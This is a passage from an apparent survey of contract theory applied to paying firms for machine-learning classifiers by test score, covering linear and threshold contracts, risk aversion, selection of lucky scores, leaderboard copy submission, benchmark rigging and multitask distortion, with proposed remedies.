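The smooth learning curve also leaves out jumps, such as a provider's switch from one language model to another. In Sreenivas and Larson's analysis of linear pay, accuracy rises with tokens towards a ceiling *M* that differs between models. Each model has a threshold *τ*, the smallest share of the value at which the provider finds it worth spending any tokens. With only one model available, the principal does best by paying a share of √*τ*, and the provider reaches an accuracy of *M*(1 − √*τ*).

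A provider with two models switches to the better one only when the provider's share passes a certain point. For example, a cheap model might have a ceiling of 60% and a *τ* of 0.01, and a better one a ceiling of 80% and a *τ* of 0.04. By the paper's formulas, the provider then switches at a share of about 38%. At that share, the principal would get 72% accuracy and keep about 44 points of it after paying the provider. If it offers a 10% share instead, it gets 54% accuracy from the cheap model and keeps about 49 points. The principal therefore chooses the cheap model, even though the better one would create more value after costs. A contract that paid only for accuracy above what the cheap model can reach might avoid this, but the principal would need to know the models.

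### Tests large enough to ignore noise

If the hospital has a larger test set, it can do better than a linear contract. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues point to a middle range in which the test is long enough for noise to hardly matter but still far too short to train a good classifier. To bring the hospital's payoff within *ε* of the best possible, the test needs on the order of

log(*d*/*ε*)/*ε*²

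cases. Learning a classifier to within *ε* of the best takes on the order of *d*/*ε*². The gap between the two is huge for a complex model, because the first grows only with the logarithm of *d*.

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which says that the chance that a score on a test of *m* cases misses the true accuracy by more than *ε* is at most 2exp(−2*mε*²). A score on 6,600 cases is within two percentage points of the true accuracy at least 99% of the time. The hospital can then use the first-best contract, which pays the cost of the desired number of records if the score reaches the accuracy that those records should produce. In practice, the hospital would have to pay more than the cost, because a payment that only covers the cost leaves the firm with an expected loss if it has any chance of failing the test. The proof does not consider that the firm might decline the job.

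### When only the firm knows how hard the task is

Even if the score measured accuracy without error, the hospital could not tell from it how difficult the task was. In an example with the same costs, the best achievable accuracy is 95% on an easy task and 85% on a hard one. The two tasks are equally likely, and only the firm knows which it faces. The first-best is 100 records in either case, which gives 94% accuracy on the easy task and 84% on the hard one.

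If the hospital offered $10,000 for either result, a firm with an easy task would deliver the 84% classifier, which needs only about nine records, and make a profit of about $9,100. To get 94% on an easy task, the hospital has to leave the firm at least that much profit.

The hospital can reduce this rent by asking for lower accuracy on hard tasks. When the score has no noise, the best contract pays $7,100 for an accuracy of 83.6%, which takes 71 records on a hard task. This costs the hospital about $1,200 when the task is hard, but it cuts the rent by about $2,900 when the task is easy. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove the general pattern, which is familiar from older contract theory. The firm does the first-best amount of work on the easy task and earns a rent, but it does less than that on the hard task and earns no rent.

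A real firm would not know the difficulty at the start either. It would learn this by labelling records and seeing how accuracy rose, and until then the hospital can't easily predict how the firm would respond to a complicated contract. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues therefore consider two simple contracts. A separating contract sets different targets for easy and hard tasks, both high enough that the firm will have discovered the difficulty before it has to choose between them. A pooling contract sets one target for all tasks and pays enough to cover the work on a hard one.

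Separating works well when the difficulties differ greatly, because the firm can distinguish them after a few records. When they are similar, treating them differently gains little, so pooling works well. In the paper's simulations, when the gap is small or large, the better of the two approaches comes close to what the hospital could achieve with a fully informed firm. It does worst at intermediate gaps, especially if the firm learns slowly.

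In an extension, the firm can also choose how carefully to label each record. It picks the same level of care whatever accuracy it is aiming for, and a hospital that knows the costs can work out that level. This suggests that the choice of label quality need not add a separate problem, though the result depends on an assumed cost curve.

### Repeated contracts

Some hospitals would buy repeatedly while the firm learns what they need. Suppose only one of several kinds of patient records suits the hospital, and the firm has to discover which from the payments it receives. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure the hospital's total regret over *T* rounds, meaning its shortfall compared with using the best classifier every round and paying nothing.

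With linear contracts, the regret grows in proportion to *T*^(3/4). If the hospital could see and direct the firm's work, the regret would grow no faster than *T*^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. The difference comes from how much data the firm collects. Over *N* paid rounds, a profit-maximizing firm collects only about *N*^(2/3) records, so its classifiers are about 1/*N*^(1/3) short of the best. The hospital's regret is then roughly *N* for the payments plus *T*/*N*^(1/3) for the errors, which is smallest when *N* is about *T*^(3/4). The hospital pays for that many rounds, then stops paying and keeps using one of the classifiers it has received.

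A hospital using linear contracts needs 10,000 times as many rounds to cut its average regret per round by a factor of ten, compared with about 1,000 times as many if it could direct the work.

### A firm that dislikes risk

The result that one test case is enough assumes the firm is indifferent to risk. With a slope of 1/4 and a single case, the firm in the first example has a 7% chance of spending $5,000 and getting nothing. A large company might accept this risk, but a small one might want a higher average payment in return, or refuse the contract.

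*Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1987) is the classic treatment of linear pay for an agent who dislikes risk. It combines linear pay with normally distributed errors and exponential utility, under which a person's dislike of a given gamble doesn't depend on their wealth. With these assumptions, one can derive the best slope in a few lines.

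Let the firm's effort *e* add *e* dollars of value to the classifier at a cost of *ce*²/2. The hospital measures that value with an error of variance *σ*², and pays a fixed fee plus *k* times the measured value. Under these assumptions, the firm treats a risky payment as worth its average minus *r*/2 times its variance, where *r* measures its dislike of risk. Its net benefit is

fee + *ke* − *ce*²/2 − *rk*²*σ*²/2,

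so it chooses *e* = *k*/*c*. The fee only divides the gain between the two sides. The best slope is therefore the one that maximises the total gain,

*k*/*c* − *k*²/(2*c*) − *rk*²*σ*²/2,

and setting the derivative to zero gives

*k* = 1/(1 + *r*·*c*·*σ*²).

If the firm doesn't mind risk, *r* is zero and the slope is 1, so the firm in effect buys the project, as in Holmström's textbook contract. The incentive should be weaker the more the firm dislikes risk or the noisier the score is.

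For a test of *m* independent cases, *σ*² is *s*²/*m*, where *s*² is the variance of the measured value when the test has just one case. The slope becomes

*k* = *m*/(*m* + *r*·*c*·*s*²).

Suppose a percentage point of accuracy is again worth $10,000, the first-best effort would raise accuracy by five points at a cost of $25,000, and the classifier is right about 85% of the time. Suppose also that the firm would pay about $500 to avoid a coin toss for $10,000. Then *r*·*c*·*s*² is about 25.

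| Test cases (*m*) | Best slope | Accuracy gained (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 1.4 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 4.9 |

The slope in this model also equals the share of the first-best gain that the two sides achieve. A single test case was enough for a firm indifferent to risk, but here it yields about 4% of that gain. The first row is only a rough guide, because the error on one right-or-wrong answer is far from normally distributed. But the share is clearly larger with 1,000 cases than with 10, which gives a hospital with a small supplier a reason to pay for a longer test.

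Luck in training, which a longer test doesn't reduce, limits this benefit. If equally diligent attempts differ by two percentage points, the best slope in the example never rises above about 0.93.

The formula also assumes that the firm can end up owing money. To offer a slope near 1 without paying for the baseline accuracy, the hospital has to deduct a fixed sum, and a firm with an unlucky score might then have to pay the hospital. In the risk-neutral model, the hospital cannot make such a deduction, so it keeps the slope low.

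### Why the line is straight

The calculation assumes a linear contract, and Holmstrom and Milgrom also showed when such a contract is best. In their model, the agent works over time and can adjust effort along the way. They attribute the advantage of linear pay partly to this freedom, because it lets an agent exploit complicated pay rules.

Under a threshold contract, a firm that tests its classifier during development can stop working once it is confident of passing, or give up when the threshold looks out of reach. Under a linear contract, each additional correct answer earns the same amount at every stage. The threshold theorem assumes that the firm chooses its training-set size once, before it sees any results, so the firm cannot adjust its effort in response to them.

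The three models differ in most of their assumptions.

| | Saig and colleagues | Ananthakrishnan and colleagues | Holmstrom and Milgrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best or recommended contract | Threshold | Linear | Linear |
| Hospital's aim | Highest accuracy within a fixed budget | Accuracy minus the value of the payment | Value minus payment |
| Firm's choices | A list of training-set sizes | Any number of records | Effort that it can adjust over time |
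| Firm's attitude to risk | Indifferent | Indifferent | Averse |
| Allowed payments | From zero to the budget | Zero or more | Any, including negative |
| What the hospital must know | Costs, and the chance of every score at each size | How fast accuracy rises with data, and that records are cheap | Cost of effort, dislike of risk and size of the noise |
| Effect of a longer test | Smaller budget | None | Stronger incentives |

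The theorems therefore don't contradict one another. A hospital with a hard spending limit and good learning-curve data is closer to the case in the first column, and one that knows little about the firm's costs is closer to the case in the second. All three models assume that the score has not been manipulated.

### Options the hospital doesn't know about

A firm may have methods that the hospital doesn't know about, such as a pretrained model that needs very few new labels. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, shows that a linear contract is best for a principal who knows only some of the agent's options and judges every contract by its worst possible result.

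Suppose a principal pays the agent one third of the output and knows of an action that would earn the agent 400 on average. The agent may have other options, but will choose one only if it earns at least as much. Since the principal keeps twice what it pays the agent, it gets at least 800 on average, whichever action the agent chooses.

The proof shows that no other shape does better than a linear contract. Any contract can be drawn as a curve of payment against output. The principal knows only that the agent will earn at least a certain amount, and some combination of average output and average payment consistent with that is worst for the principal. Carroll draws a straight line that touches the curve's outer boundary at that worst point and lies on or above the curve everywhere else. A contract that follows this line pays the agent at least as much as the original and guarantees the principal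 at least as much. Removing any fixed payment from it leaves a linear contract that is better still for the principal.

Carroll also gives a formula for the slope. If the known action costs *c* and produces an average output of *y*, the best slope is √(*c*/*y*) and the guarantee is (√*y* − √*c*)². In the first example, the known action that gives the highest guarantee is labelling 22 records. The hospital should then offer a slope of about 0.05, which guarantees it at least $817,500 on average, or 88% of the first-best. A slope of 1/4 guarantees only 75%, but the hospital can use it without knowing what records cost.

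Dütting and colleagues describe a related theorem that closely fits a noisy test. If the principal knows only the cost and average result of each action, and not how results vary, a linear contract again gives the principal the best worst-case payoff. A hospital that can estimate the average accuracy from each training-set size, but doesn't trust the binomial formula, is in roughly this position.

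Carroll's guarantee depends on limited liability and on the agent's unknown options being very varied. It also assumes that the principal judges a contract only by its worst case, which few buyers would do. *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a principal can get a better guarantee by choosing the slope at random, and that the gain can be arbitrarily large. The agent still sees only a linear contract. The advantage disappears if the agent's options can depend on the slope drawn.

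These models assume that the principal pays for the thing it values, which is their most important limit when applied to test scores. A noisy score is good enough because its average equals the true accuracy. But if one of the firm's unknown methods raises the score without raising accuracy, the firm can earn more while the hospital gets less, and the guarantee fails. The economist George Baker's model of distorted performance measures starts from this difference between what the principal pays for and what it values.

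### Finding a good slope

A hospital that doesn't know the firm's costs could try several slopes and keep the best. Linear contracts are much easier to learn this way than contracts that set a separate payment for every score. Dütting and colleagues report that, over *S* rounds with a fresh agent each time, a principal can learn a linear contract with a total regret of about *S*^(2/3). For general contracts with *m* possible results, the regret can be at least on the order of *S*^(1 − 1/(*m*+2)). A test of 100 cases has 101 possible scores, so the exponent is about 0.99 and the principal hardly learns at all. Linear contracts are easier because setting the slope slightly too high costs the principal only slightly too much, whereas a small error in a general contract can change the agent's behaviour completely. However, the cases where general contracts are this hard to learn need an enormous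 number of possible actions and may be rare in practice.

A principal can use past data instead of trial and error to choose the slope. Høgsgaard (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Linear Contracts*, shows that a sample of on the order of ln(1/*δ*)/*ε*² agents is enough to find a slope within *ε* of the best with probability at least 1 − *δ*, however many actions each agent has. But the principal must be able to work out how the sampled agents would respond to any slope. The proven constant is also large, so the theorem requires about three million agents when *ε* is 0.1 and *δ* is 0.05. Høgsgaard did not try to reduce the constant, and a much smaller sample may be enough.

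The method Georgiadis and Powell (2022) propose in *A/B Contracts* requires results from only two contracts, the current one and a trial one, offered to comparable groups of workers. Under standard assumptions, comparing the two sets of results shows how strongly workers respond to incentives, which is enough to predict the effect of any small change in the contract. They tested the method on data from an experiment in which people did a simple task under different piece rates and bonuses. On average, a contract based on one such comparison achieved about 68% of the profit gain available to an employer who knew everything about the workers. In a second experiment, on data entry, the figure was about 75%.

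For the hospital in the first example, a trial might compare slopes of 0.25 and 0.15. The lower slope would reduce accuracy by about 0.6 percentage points and raise what the hospital keeps from $697,500 to about $785,600, so the hospital could tell from the trial that the lower slope is better, even without knowing what a record costs. But to estimate the 0.6-point difference with a standard error of 0.2 points, it would need about 34,000 cases in each test. Choosing a good slope may therefore take a great many test cases, even though one is enough to run a linear contract with a risk-neutral firm.

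## Theory: agents who choose whether and how often to be tested

In the contracts so far, the firm delivers one classifier and takes one test. Noise in the score makes such a contract more expensive for the hospital, but the firm can do little to exploit it. When the firm decides whether to take the test and how many times, it can exploit the noise by keeping only the lucky scores.

### The best of many scores

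Suppose a developer has twenty classifiers, each right for 83% of patients, and tests each one on 1,000 cases. Each score has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. The best of the twenty scores will be about 85.2% on average, which is 2.2 points above the true accuracy.

If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the average excess is the standard error multiplied by

E[max(*Z*₁, …, *Z*ₖ)],

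the expected value of the largest of *k* draws from a standard normal distribution. This is 0.56 for two draws, 1.87 for twenty and 2.51 for a hundred.

| Models tested | Excess with 100 cases (points) | With 1,000 cases | With 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 7 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 9 | 3.0 | 0.9 |

The excess grows slowly with the number of models and is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of test cases. Going from 20 models to 100 raises it by about a third, which the hospital could offset by using 80% more test cases.

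Real developers usually gain less than the table suggests. Similar models tested on the same cases tend to get the same ones wrong. If their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*), so a correlation of 0.75 would halve it. The models may also differ in true accuracy, so choosing the top score partly means choosing a better model. If true accuracy also varied by 1.2 points, the best of twenty scores would be about 3.2 points above the average, and half of that gap would come from higher true accuracy.

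A larger test removes only the noise from sampling cases. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) applies the same formula to Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 there. With the number of votes a model typically has at launch, picking the best of 27 variants raises the rating by about 10 points. If a single automatic judge with a fixed prompt replaced the voters, the gain would be 41 points, because the quirks of that judge and prompt don't average out over more comparisons. A design that averages over such choices reduces the gain to 7 points.

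Allowing repeated attempts can remove a firm's incentive to train a better model. In the earlier example, the hospital offered $40,600 for 83 correct answers out of 100, which was just enough to make the firm train an 85% model for $20,000 instead of handing over its old 80% model. Now suppose the firm can take the test five times, on fresh cases each time, and needs to pass only once. The old model has a 79% chance of passing, so it earns the firm about $32,200 on average for no work. The new model will almost certainly pass, but it leaves the firm about $20,600 after the cost of training, so the firm keeps the old model.

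A hospital that expected five attempts could raise the pass mark to 87. It would need to offer only about $29,900, less than for a single attempt, because five tests provide more information than one. Pooling the five tests into a single 500-case test would cut the payment further, to about $23,000. So the harm comes from attempts that the hospital didn't allow for in the contract.

### Testing a product that doesn't work

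Even a single trial of a useless product can be worth running. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) studies a regulator that approves a product if the p-value from its trial is no higher than a threshold *τ*. The p-value is the probability that a useless product would do at least as well by luck. The company running the trial pays a cost *C* and earns a reward *R* if the product is approved.

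A useless product therefore passes with a probability of up to *τ*. Testing it is profitable on average when

*τR* > *C*.

In the paper's example, a trial costs 1 and approval is worth 100, so companies with useless products enter once the threshold reaches 0.01. Only 1% of the companies are promising, meaning their product has an 80% chance of working. The promising companies enter at a much stricter threshold, about 0.0005, because a product that works is more likely to pass.

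The share of approved products that are useless can therefore jump. When the threshold is just below 0.01, only promising companies enter, and the share is about 3%. At 0.01, all the other companies find it worthwhile to enter too, and the share rises to about 93%.

Bates and colleagues also show how the regulator can limit this share without knowing what the companies believe. A company that enters must expect at least to break even, so its chance of approval must be at least *C*/*R*. The chance that its product is useless and still passes is at most *τ*. Dividing the second number by the first shows that the probability that an approved product is useless is at most

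*τR*/*C*.

A threshold of *C*/(4*R*) thus keeps bad approvals below 25%. This holds even if the companies' beliefs are wrong, as long as the companies as a group aren't losing money.

For American drug trials, the paper assumes a cost of $50 million and two trials, each of which a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing. The bound is then about 1% for a drug worth $1 billion and 12.5% for one worth $10 billion. For a drug worth $100 billion it exceeds 100%, so it is uninformative. These figures are probably too pessimistic about profitable drugs, since they assume that a useless drug earns as much as an effective one once on the market. The bound is most worrying where entry is nearly free. If submitting a model to a leaderboard costs almost nothing, *C*/*R* is close to zero, and no practical threshold will keep out entrants who hope to pass by luck.

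A company that dislikes risk is less willing to test a useless product. Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, derive a tighter bound that accounts for this. In one of their examples, a company with a wealth of 20 can pay 10 for a trial and win 100. If the company is indifferent to risk, it will test a useless product once the threshold reaches 0.10. If it has the strongest dislike of risk they consider, the threshold must reach about 0.22, according to their formula.

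The regulator can therefore use a looser threshold when companies are cautious. If it wrongly assumes that they are indifferent to risk, it may set a threshold so strict that even companies with good products choose not to be tested.

Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, let the company choose the size of the trial as well. A company with an ineffective product chooses the smallest trial allowed, because adding patients would cost more and make failure more likely. Similarly, a firm with a weak model would choose the shortest test the hospital allowed, so the hospital should at least set a minimum length.

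A product exactly as good as the existing one passes with probability *τ* whatever the size of the trial. It therefore breaks even when *τ* equals the cost of the smallest trial, including fixed costs, divided by the revenue from approval. Hossain and colleagues call this the critical p-value. When the threshold is below this value, no ineffective product enters, so tightening it further prevents no bad approvals and can only turn away effective products. For a cancer drug with revenue of around $5 billion, they put the critical value between 0.1 and 0.2, which suggests that the usual 0.05 may discourage some effective drugs. But their cost figures are rough, and a threshold as loose as 0.1 to 0.2 would attract ineffective drugs with much higher expected revenue.

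Loosening the threshold brings in products that are only slightly better than existing ones, and many of these fail. The failure rate among effective products tested can therefore rise even when the number approved increases, so the regulator could easily misread its records when adjusting the threshold.

### Paying engineers for launches

Software companies face the same problem with their own staff. An engineer builds a feature, and the company tries it on some users in an A/B test. If the measured improvement is statistically significant, the company launches the feature. In *False Positives and Innovation Incentives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask how to pay the engineer, who knows more than the company about how good the feature is likely to be.

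Their contract combines a bonus *β* for every launch with a share *α* of the feature's long-run value *θ*. If the feature turns out to be harmful, the engineer bears part of the loss, up to a cap *r*. After a launch, the engineer receives

*β* + max(*αθ*, −*r*).

The test costs the engineer *c*, mostly in effort, and the company *κ*. At the usual significance level, a feature that does nothing launches 2.5% of the time. A launch bonus of more than 40 times *c* would therefore make it worthwhile to test features the engineer knows are useless.

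The company could instead pay no bonus and give the engineer a share equal to *c*/(*c* + *κ*). Without a cap on losses, the engineer would then receive that fraction of the net gain from every test, and the company would keep the remaining *κ*/(*c* + *κ*). The engineer would therefore run a test exactly when it benefited the two sides together.

A cap on the engineer's losses can break this arrangement, but only because the test is noisy. Noise lets some harmful features launch, and the cap spares the engineer part of the resulting loss. If the test were perfectly accurate, no harmful feature would launch and the cap would never apply.

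Liu and colleagues find that the best contract is often a launch bonus and nothing else. They judge a contract by how much it guarantees the company, as a fraction of what the company could earn if it knew everything the engineer knows. When features that don't work as hoped have no effect, which they think is common, a launch bonus alone guarantees the largest fraction, whatever the cap.

Suppose testing a feature costs the engineer $11,250 and the company $63,750. The feature has a 60% chance of being worth what the engineer expects and a 40% chance of doing nothing. With a noise level from the paper's numerical examples, a test breaks even when the engineer expects the feature to be worth about $200,000. A bonus of about $29,200 makes the engineer test features above that value and no others. This bonus guarantees the company about 92% of the full-information payoff, compared with 85%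 under the proportional share.

The bonus does better because it rewards quality, since good features launch more often, while the payment doesn't grow with the feature's value. If the engineer expects a feature to be worth $400,000, their average profit is about $6,500 under the bonus and $24,600 under the share. But the company has to know the engineer's costs. If a test cost the engineer only $700, the same bonus would make it profitable to test features that do nothing.

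When the feature is probably good enough to justify a test but might be harmful, the answer depends on how severe the harm could be. Testing is worthwhile if the possible harm is severe, because the test will almost certainly catch it, and also if the harm is slight. In between, the company wants the engineer not to test, because the test could miss the harm and the harm is large enough to matter.

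If the engineer's losses have a very low cap, no contract can separate these cases. If the cap is high, the proportional share separates them. If the cap is in between, the company must combine a smaller share with a bonus. With a smaller share, a feature must be more harmful before the engineer's losses reach the cap, so those losses still grow with harm when the harm is moderate. The bonus keeps good features worth testing. Even then, the company's guarantee can be zero if the engineer bears a large part of the cost of testing.

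These results assume that the company knows the chance that a feature turns out as the engineer expects. If it knows much less, no contract of this kind guarantees it a positive fraction in every case. A guarantee is possible for sufficiently profitable experiments, but the contract must include a share of the value, and the best contracts also add a bonus. A bonus alone fails because a feature with a tiny chance of enormous success may launch less often than a useless one, so a bonus small enough to discourage the useless feature would also discourage the promising one.

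### Several copies in a ranking

A ranking gives developers a further reason to make several attempts, since the prize usually depends on their best entry and not on their average one. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, model a site like Chatbot Arena on which developers can submit copies of the same model under different names. Each model *j* has a true quality *R*ⱼ, and it beats model *i* in a vote with probability

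e^(*R*ⱼ)/(e^(*R*ⱼ) + e^(*R*ᵢ)).

The site estimates the qualities from a limited number of votes, so each copy gets its own lucky or unlucky rating. If *n* developers have equally good models, each has a 1/*n* chance of coming first. A developer that submits *k* copies raises its chance to

*k*/(*k* + *n* − 1).

If ten developers have equally good models, entering five copies instead of one raises a developer's chance of winning from 10% to 36%. Hays and colleagues prove that an extra copy also helps when models differ in quality, if the model has a real but uncertain chance of winning and there are enough models and votes. A copy can also hurt its developer's other entries by competing with them, but this effect becomes small.

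They then ran simulations that treated the site's published ratings from January 2026 as the true qualities. Some models rose by seven or more places with one extra copy. The gains were largest in specialised rankings with fewer than 30 votes per pair of models, and in the crowded middle of the table, where a small change in rating moves a model past many others. The best and worst models gained little. The simulated voters followed the site's statistical model exactly, so noise alone could produce these gains.

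Their solution is to make each developer rank its own models in advance. If a model's rating exceeds that of any model its developer ranked above it, the site lowers it to match. A developer that submits two identical copies must therefore name a favourite before seeing the votes. If the favourite gets the lower rating, the site lowers the other copy's rating to match, so the developer's best rating is whatever the favourite gets. In the simulations, extra copies brought almost no gain under this rule, and the overall ranking became more accurate unless developers ranked their own models very badly. A developer could still cheat by submitting copies one at a time and ranking each new copy above the last until one happened to get a high rating.

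### Training on the test's tasks

A developer can also raise a model's rank by training it on the test's own tasks, which distorts the score rather than adding noise to it. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculate how many tasks a developer would have to train on to reach first place. They treat each task as a voter who ranks the models, so training on a task is like bribing a voter to move one candidate up.

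When a benchmark ranks models by their average score, the best strategy is to train on the tasks with the most room for improvement. Suppose a model trails the leader by an average of 5 points over 57 subjects, or 285 points in total. If it could gain 40 points on each of its weakest subjects, training on eight of them would be enough to overtake the leader. A benchmark can make this harder by ranking models on their mean win rate, which is the share of competitors a model matches or beats on each task, averaged over all tasks. A large gain on one task then counts only for the number of competitors the model overtakes on that task.

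The table shows how many tasks a typical model would need on the benchmarks MMLU (multiple-choice exams) and BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning problems).

| Ranking rule | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Majority of tasks won against each rival | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

These are medians over all the models on each leaderboard, and strong models need fewer tasks. On MMLU, 14% of models could take first place under the average score by training on five subjects or fewer. Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the smallest set of tasks needed to take first place under mean win rate is NP-hard, but this gives little protection, since they found exact solutions for both benchmarks with standard software. They assume that training on a task produces a perfect score and does no harm elsewhere,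 so real rigging would be harder. A drawback of mean win rate is that a model's position can depend on which other models are compared.

### Comparing the remedies

An entry fee for each attempt can deter repeated testing without anyone counting the attempts. In the hospital's contract with 100 test cases, each attempt with the old model is worth about $11,000 to the firm, so a fee of that size removes the gain from repeated attempts. A firm that has trained the new model would still break even on its first attempt, and could profitably pay again after an unlucky failure. The fee also recovers the rent that the firm would otherwise earn. But it requires the firm to risk its own money, which limited liability may rule out, and it could deter a small firm with a good model. On a public leaderboard, the fee would have to reflect the commercial value of a high rank, which the organiser may not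 know.

A limit on submissions avoids these problems if the organiser can enforce it, but that is difficult when a developer can open several accounts or alter a model slightly and call it new. With self-ranking, the organiser doesn't need to know which models are copies.

Stricter thresholds make honest firms more likely to fail. If the hospital raised its pass mark to 87 to allow for five attempts, a firm that trained the new model and submitted it once would have only a 35% chance of passing. The right adjustment also depends on the number of attempts, which outsiders often can't see. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) shows that when a developer picks the best of several private variants, the evidence required for a claim must rise in proportion to the number of variants. A claim that needed evidence of 20 to 1 for a single model would need up to 540 to 1 for the best of 27. The paper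 proposes making developers register their variants in advance.

Without such a register, someone has to guess how many variants were hidden. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) calculates how well a claim holds up under different guesses. It also cites McCloskey and Michaillat, who instead model how researchers search for significant results and recommend dividing the usual significance threshold by about five in medicine. Neither approach helps if someone has manipulated the leaderboard votes.

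Fresh test data removes the selection error completely when the developer has to choose its model first. The best of the twenty classifiers scored 85.2% on the original cases but would average 83% on new ones. Hays and colleagues therefore see no harm in private testing as long as the public ranking uses only votes collected afterwards. Private tests could even help developers rank their own models correctly. Fresh data doesn't help if the developer can retest repeatedly, since every new test is another chance to be lucky. Fresh data is also the only one of these remedies that works against a developer who has trained on the old test questions, although the new questions must differ enough that the same training doesn't help. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) describes another approach in its review of earlier work, which is to tune every model for the benchmark before testing it, so that developers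 gain less from their own tuning.

Pay tied to later value reduces the reward for a lucky pass. Shi and colleagues find that a regulator can set a much looser threshold when a product that doesn't work earns little after approval. If a trial costs 10 and the company is indifferent to risk, a useless product becomes worth testing at a threshold of 0.10 when it would earn 100 after approval, but only at 0.40 when it would earn 25.

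The hospital could do something similar by holding back part of the payment until it had a year of results from real patients. Those results would also show whether the classifier did well only on the test. But the firm would wait longer to be paid, and the hospital would have to find out which patients the classifier had sorted correctly, including those the hospital had sent home.

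## Theory: scores that leave out part of what the principal wants

Most of the contracts so far have paid for accuracy, which was what the hospital wanted. But a hospital also wants a triage classifier to handle rare illnesses, warn nurses when its prediction is uncertain, and keep working after the hospital changes its record system. A test on a few hundred ordinary cases measures little of this. Economists first studied the problem in workers and schoolteachers, and found conditions under which paying by score is worse than paying a flat fee.

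### An unmeasured second task

Holmstrom and Milgrom's 1991 article on agents with several tasks begins with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. The article's model supports the opponents' prediction when the two kinds of teaching compete for the same time.

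The same can happen in a firm whose engineers divide their time between ordinary cases, which the hospital's test measures, and rare illnesses, which it doesn't. Let *B*₁ and *B*₂ be the value to the hospital of one more unit of work on each. Let *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ measure how fast the cost of each task rises as the firm does more of it, and let *C*₁₂ measure how much work on one raises the cost of further work on the other. If the firm does at least some work on rare illnesses unprompted, the best slope for a linear contract is

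*k* = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂)/(1 + *rσ*²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)),

where *r* is again the firm's dislike of risk and *σ*² the variance of the score.

The ratio *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is the amount of work on rare illnesses that the firm drops for each extra unit of work on ordinary ones. The top line is the value of better test performance minus the value of the work the firm drops to achieve it. Suppose both tasks are worth 1 per unit and each unit of tested work displaces half a unit of untested work. The best slope is then 0.5 even if the test has no noise. If the untested work is instead worth more than twice as much as the tested work, the best slope is negative, and a hospital that can't charge for high scores should ignore the score. If the two tasks help each other, so that *C*₁₂ is negative, the hospital should pay more for test performance than it otherwise would.

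In Holmstrom and Milgrom's starkest result, a homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not whether the builder takes care. A careless job is worth nothing. The builder will work a certain number of hours without a bonus, and an hour spent on speed is as tiring as an hour spent on care. Under a flat fee, the builder doesn't mind how those hours are divided and does as the homeowner asks. Any bonus for speed, however small, leads the builder to spend every hour on speed, which leaves the job worthless. The best linear contract is therefore a flat fee, even if the builder is indifferent to risk.

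This argument applies better to a hospital's own salaried data scientists than to an outside firm, because it relies on the agent doing useful work without a bonus. Few firms would label 10,000 records without one, and a purely commercial supplier paid a flat fee will do the hasty job.

Some employers seem to behave as the theory predicts. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on makers of electronic components, which found that the difficulty of measuring individual sales best predicted whether a company employed its own sales force. They also cite fast-food chains, where franchisees pay at most 10% of their sales in royalties and so have strong incentives, while the managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically have no explicit incentives. But employees and contractors differ in other ways that could explain these patterns.

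The multitask model also suggests remedies other than weaker pay. The hospital could split the work by how easy it is to measure, paying one firm by its test score and another a flat fee to work on rare illnesses. It could also add contract requirements that it can check, such as a minimum number of labelled records for each rare illness.

Paying directly for the neglected task is less promising when the hospital can measure it only poorly. *Misaligned Agents* (2026) argues that stronger pay for a poorly measured task makes gaming worse, and proposes choosing the agent carefully instead. In *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026) show that investors may do best to appoint a manager who cares too much about the poorly measured goal, because the investors can then pay strongly for profit without distorting the manager's choices. Similarly, a hospital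 could hire a firm known for its commitment to rare illnesses and pay it well for accuracy, provided that the commitment is real.

### A score that rewards useless work

A score can also reward work that the hospital doesn't want. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) showed that when pay depends on something other than the principal's objective, the contract generally falls short of the first-best even if the agent doesn't mind risk. *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) sets out a simple linear version that grew out of this work.

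The firm can take several actions, and *a* lists how much it does of each. The lists *f* and *g* give how much a unit of each action adds to the hospital's value and to the score, respectively. The total value is *f*·*a*, the sum of the products of matching entries, and the score is *g*·*a*. The firm's cost is |*a*|²/2, where |*a*|² is the sum of the squared entries of *a*.

If the hospital pays *k* per point, the firm maximises

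*k*(*g*·*a*) − |*a*|²/2,

and chooses *a* = *kg*. It does each kind of work in proportion to its effect on the score, and *f* plays no part. The value of this work minus its cost is

*k*(*f*·*g*) − *k*²|*g*|²/2,

which is largest when

*k* = *f*·*g*/|*g*|².

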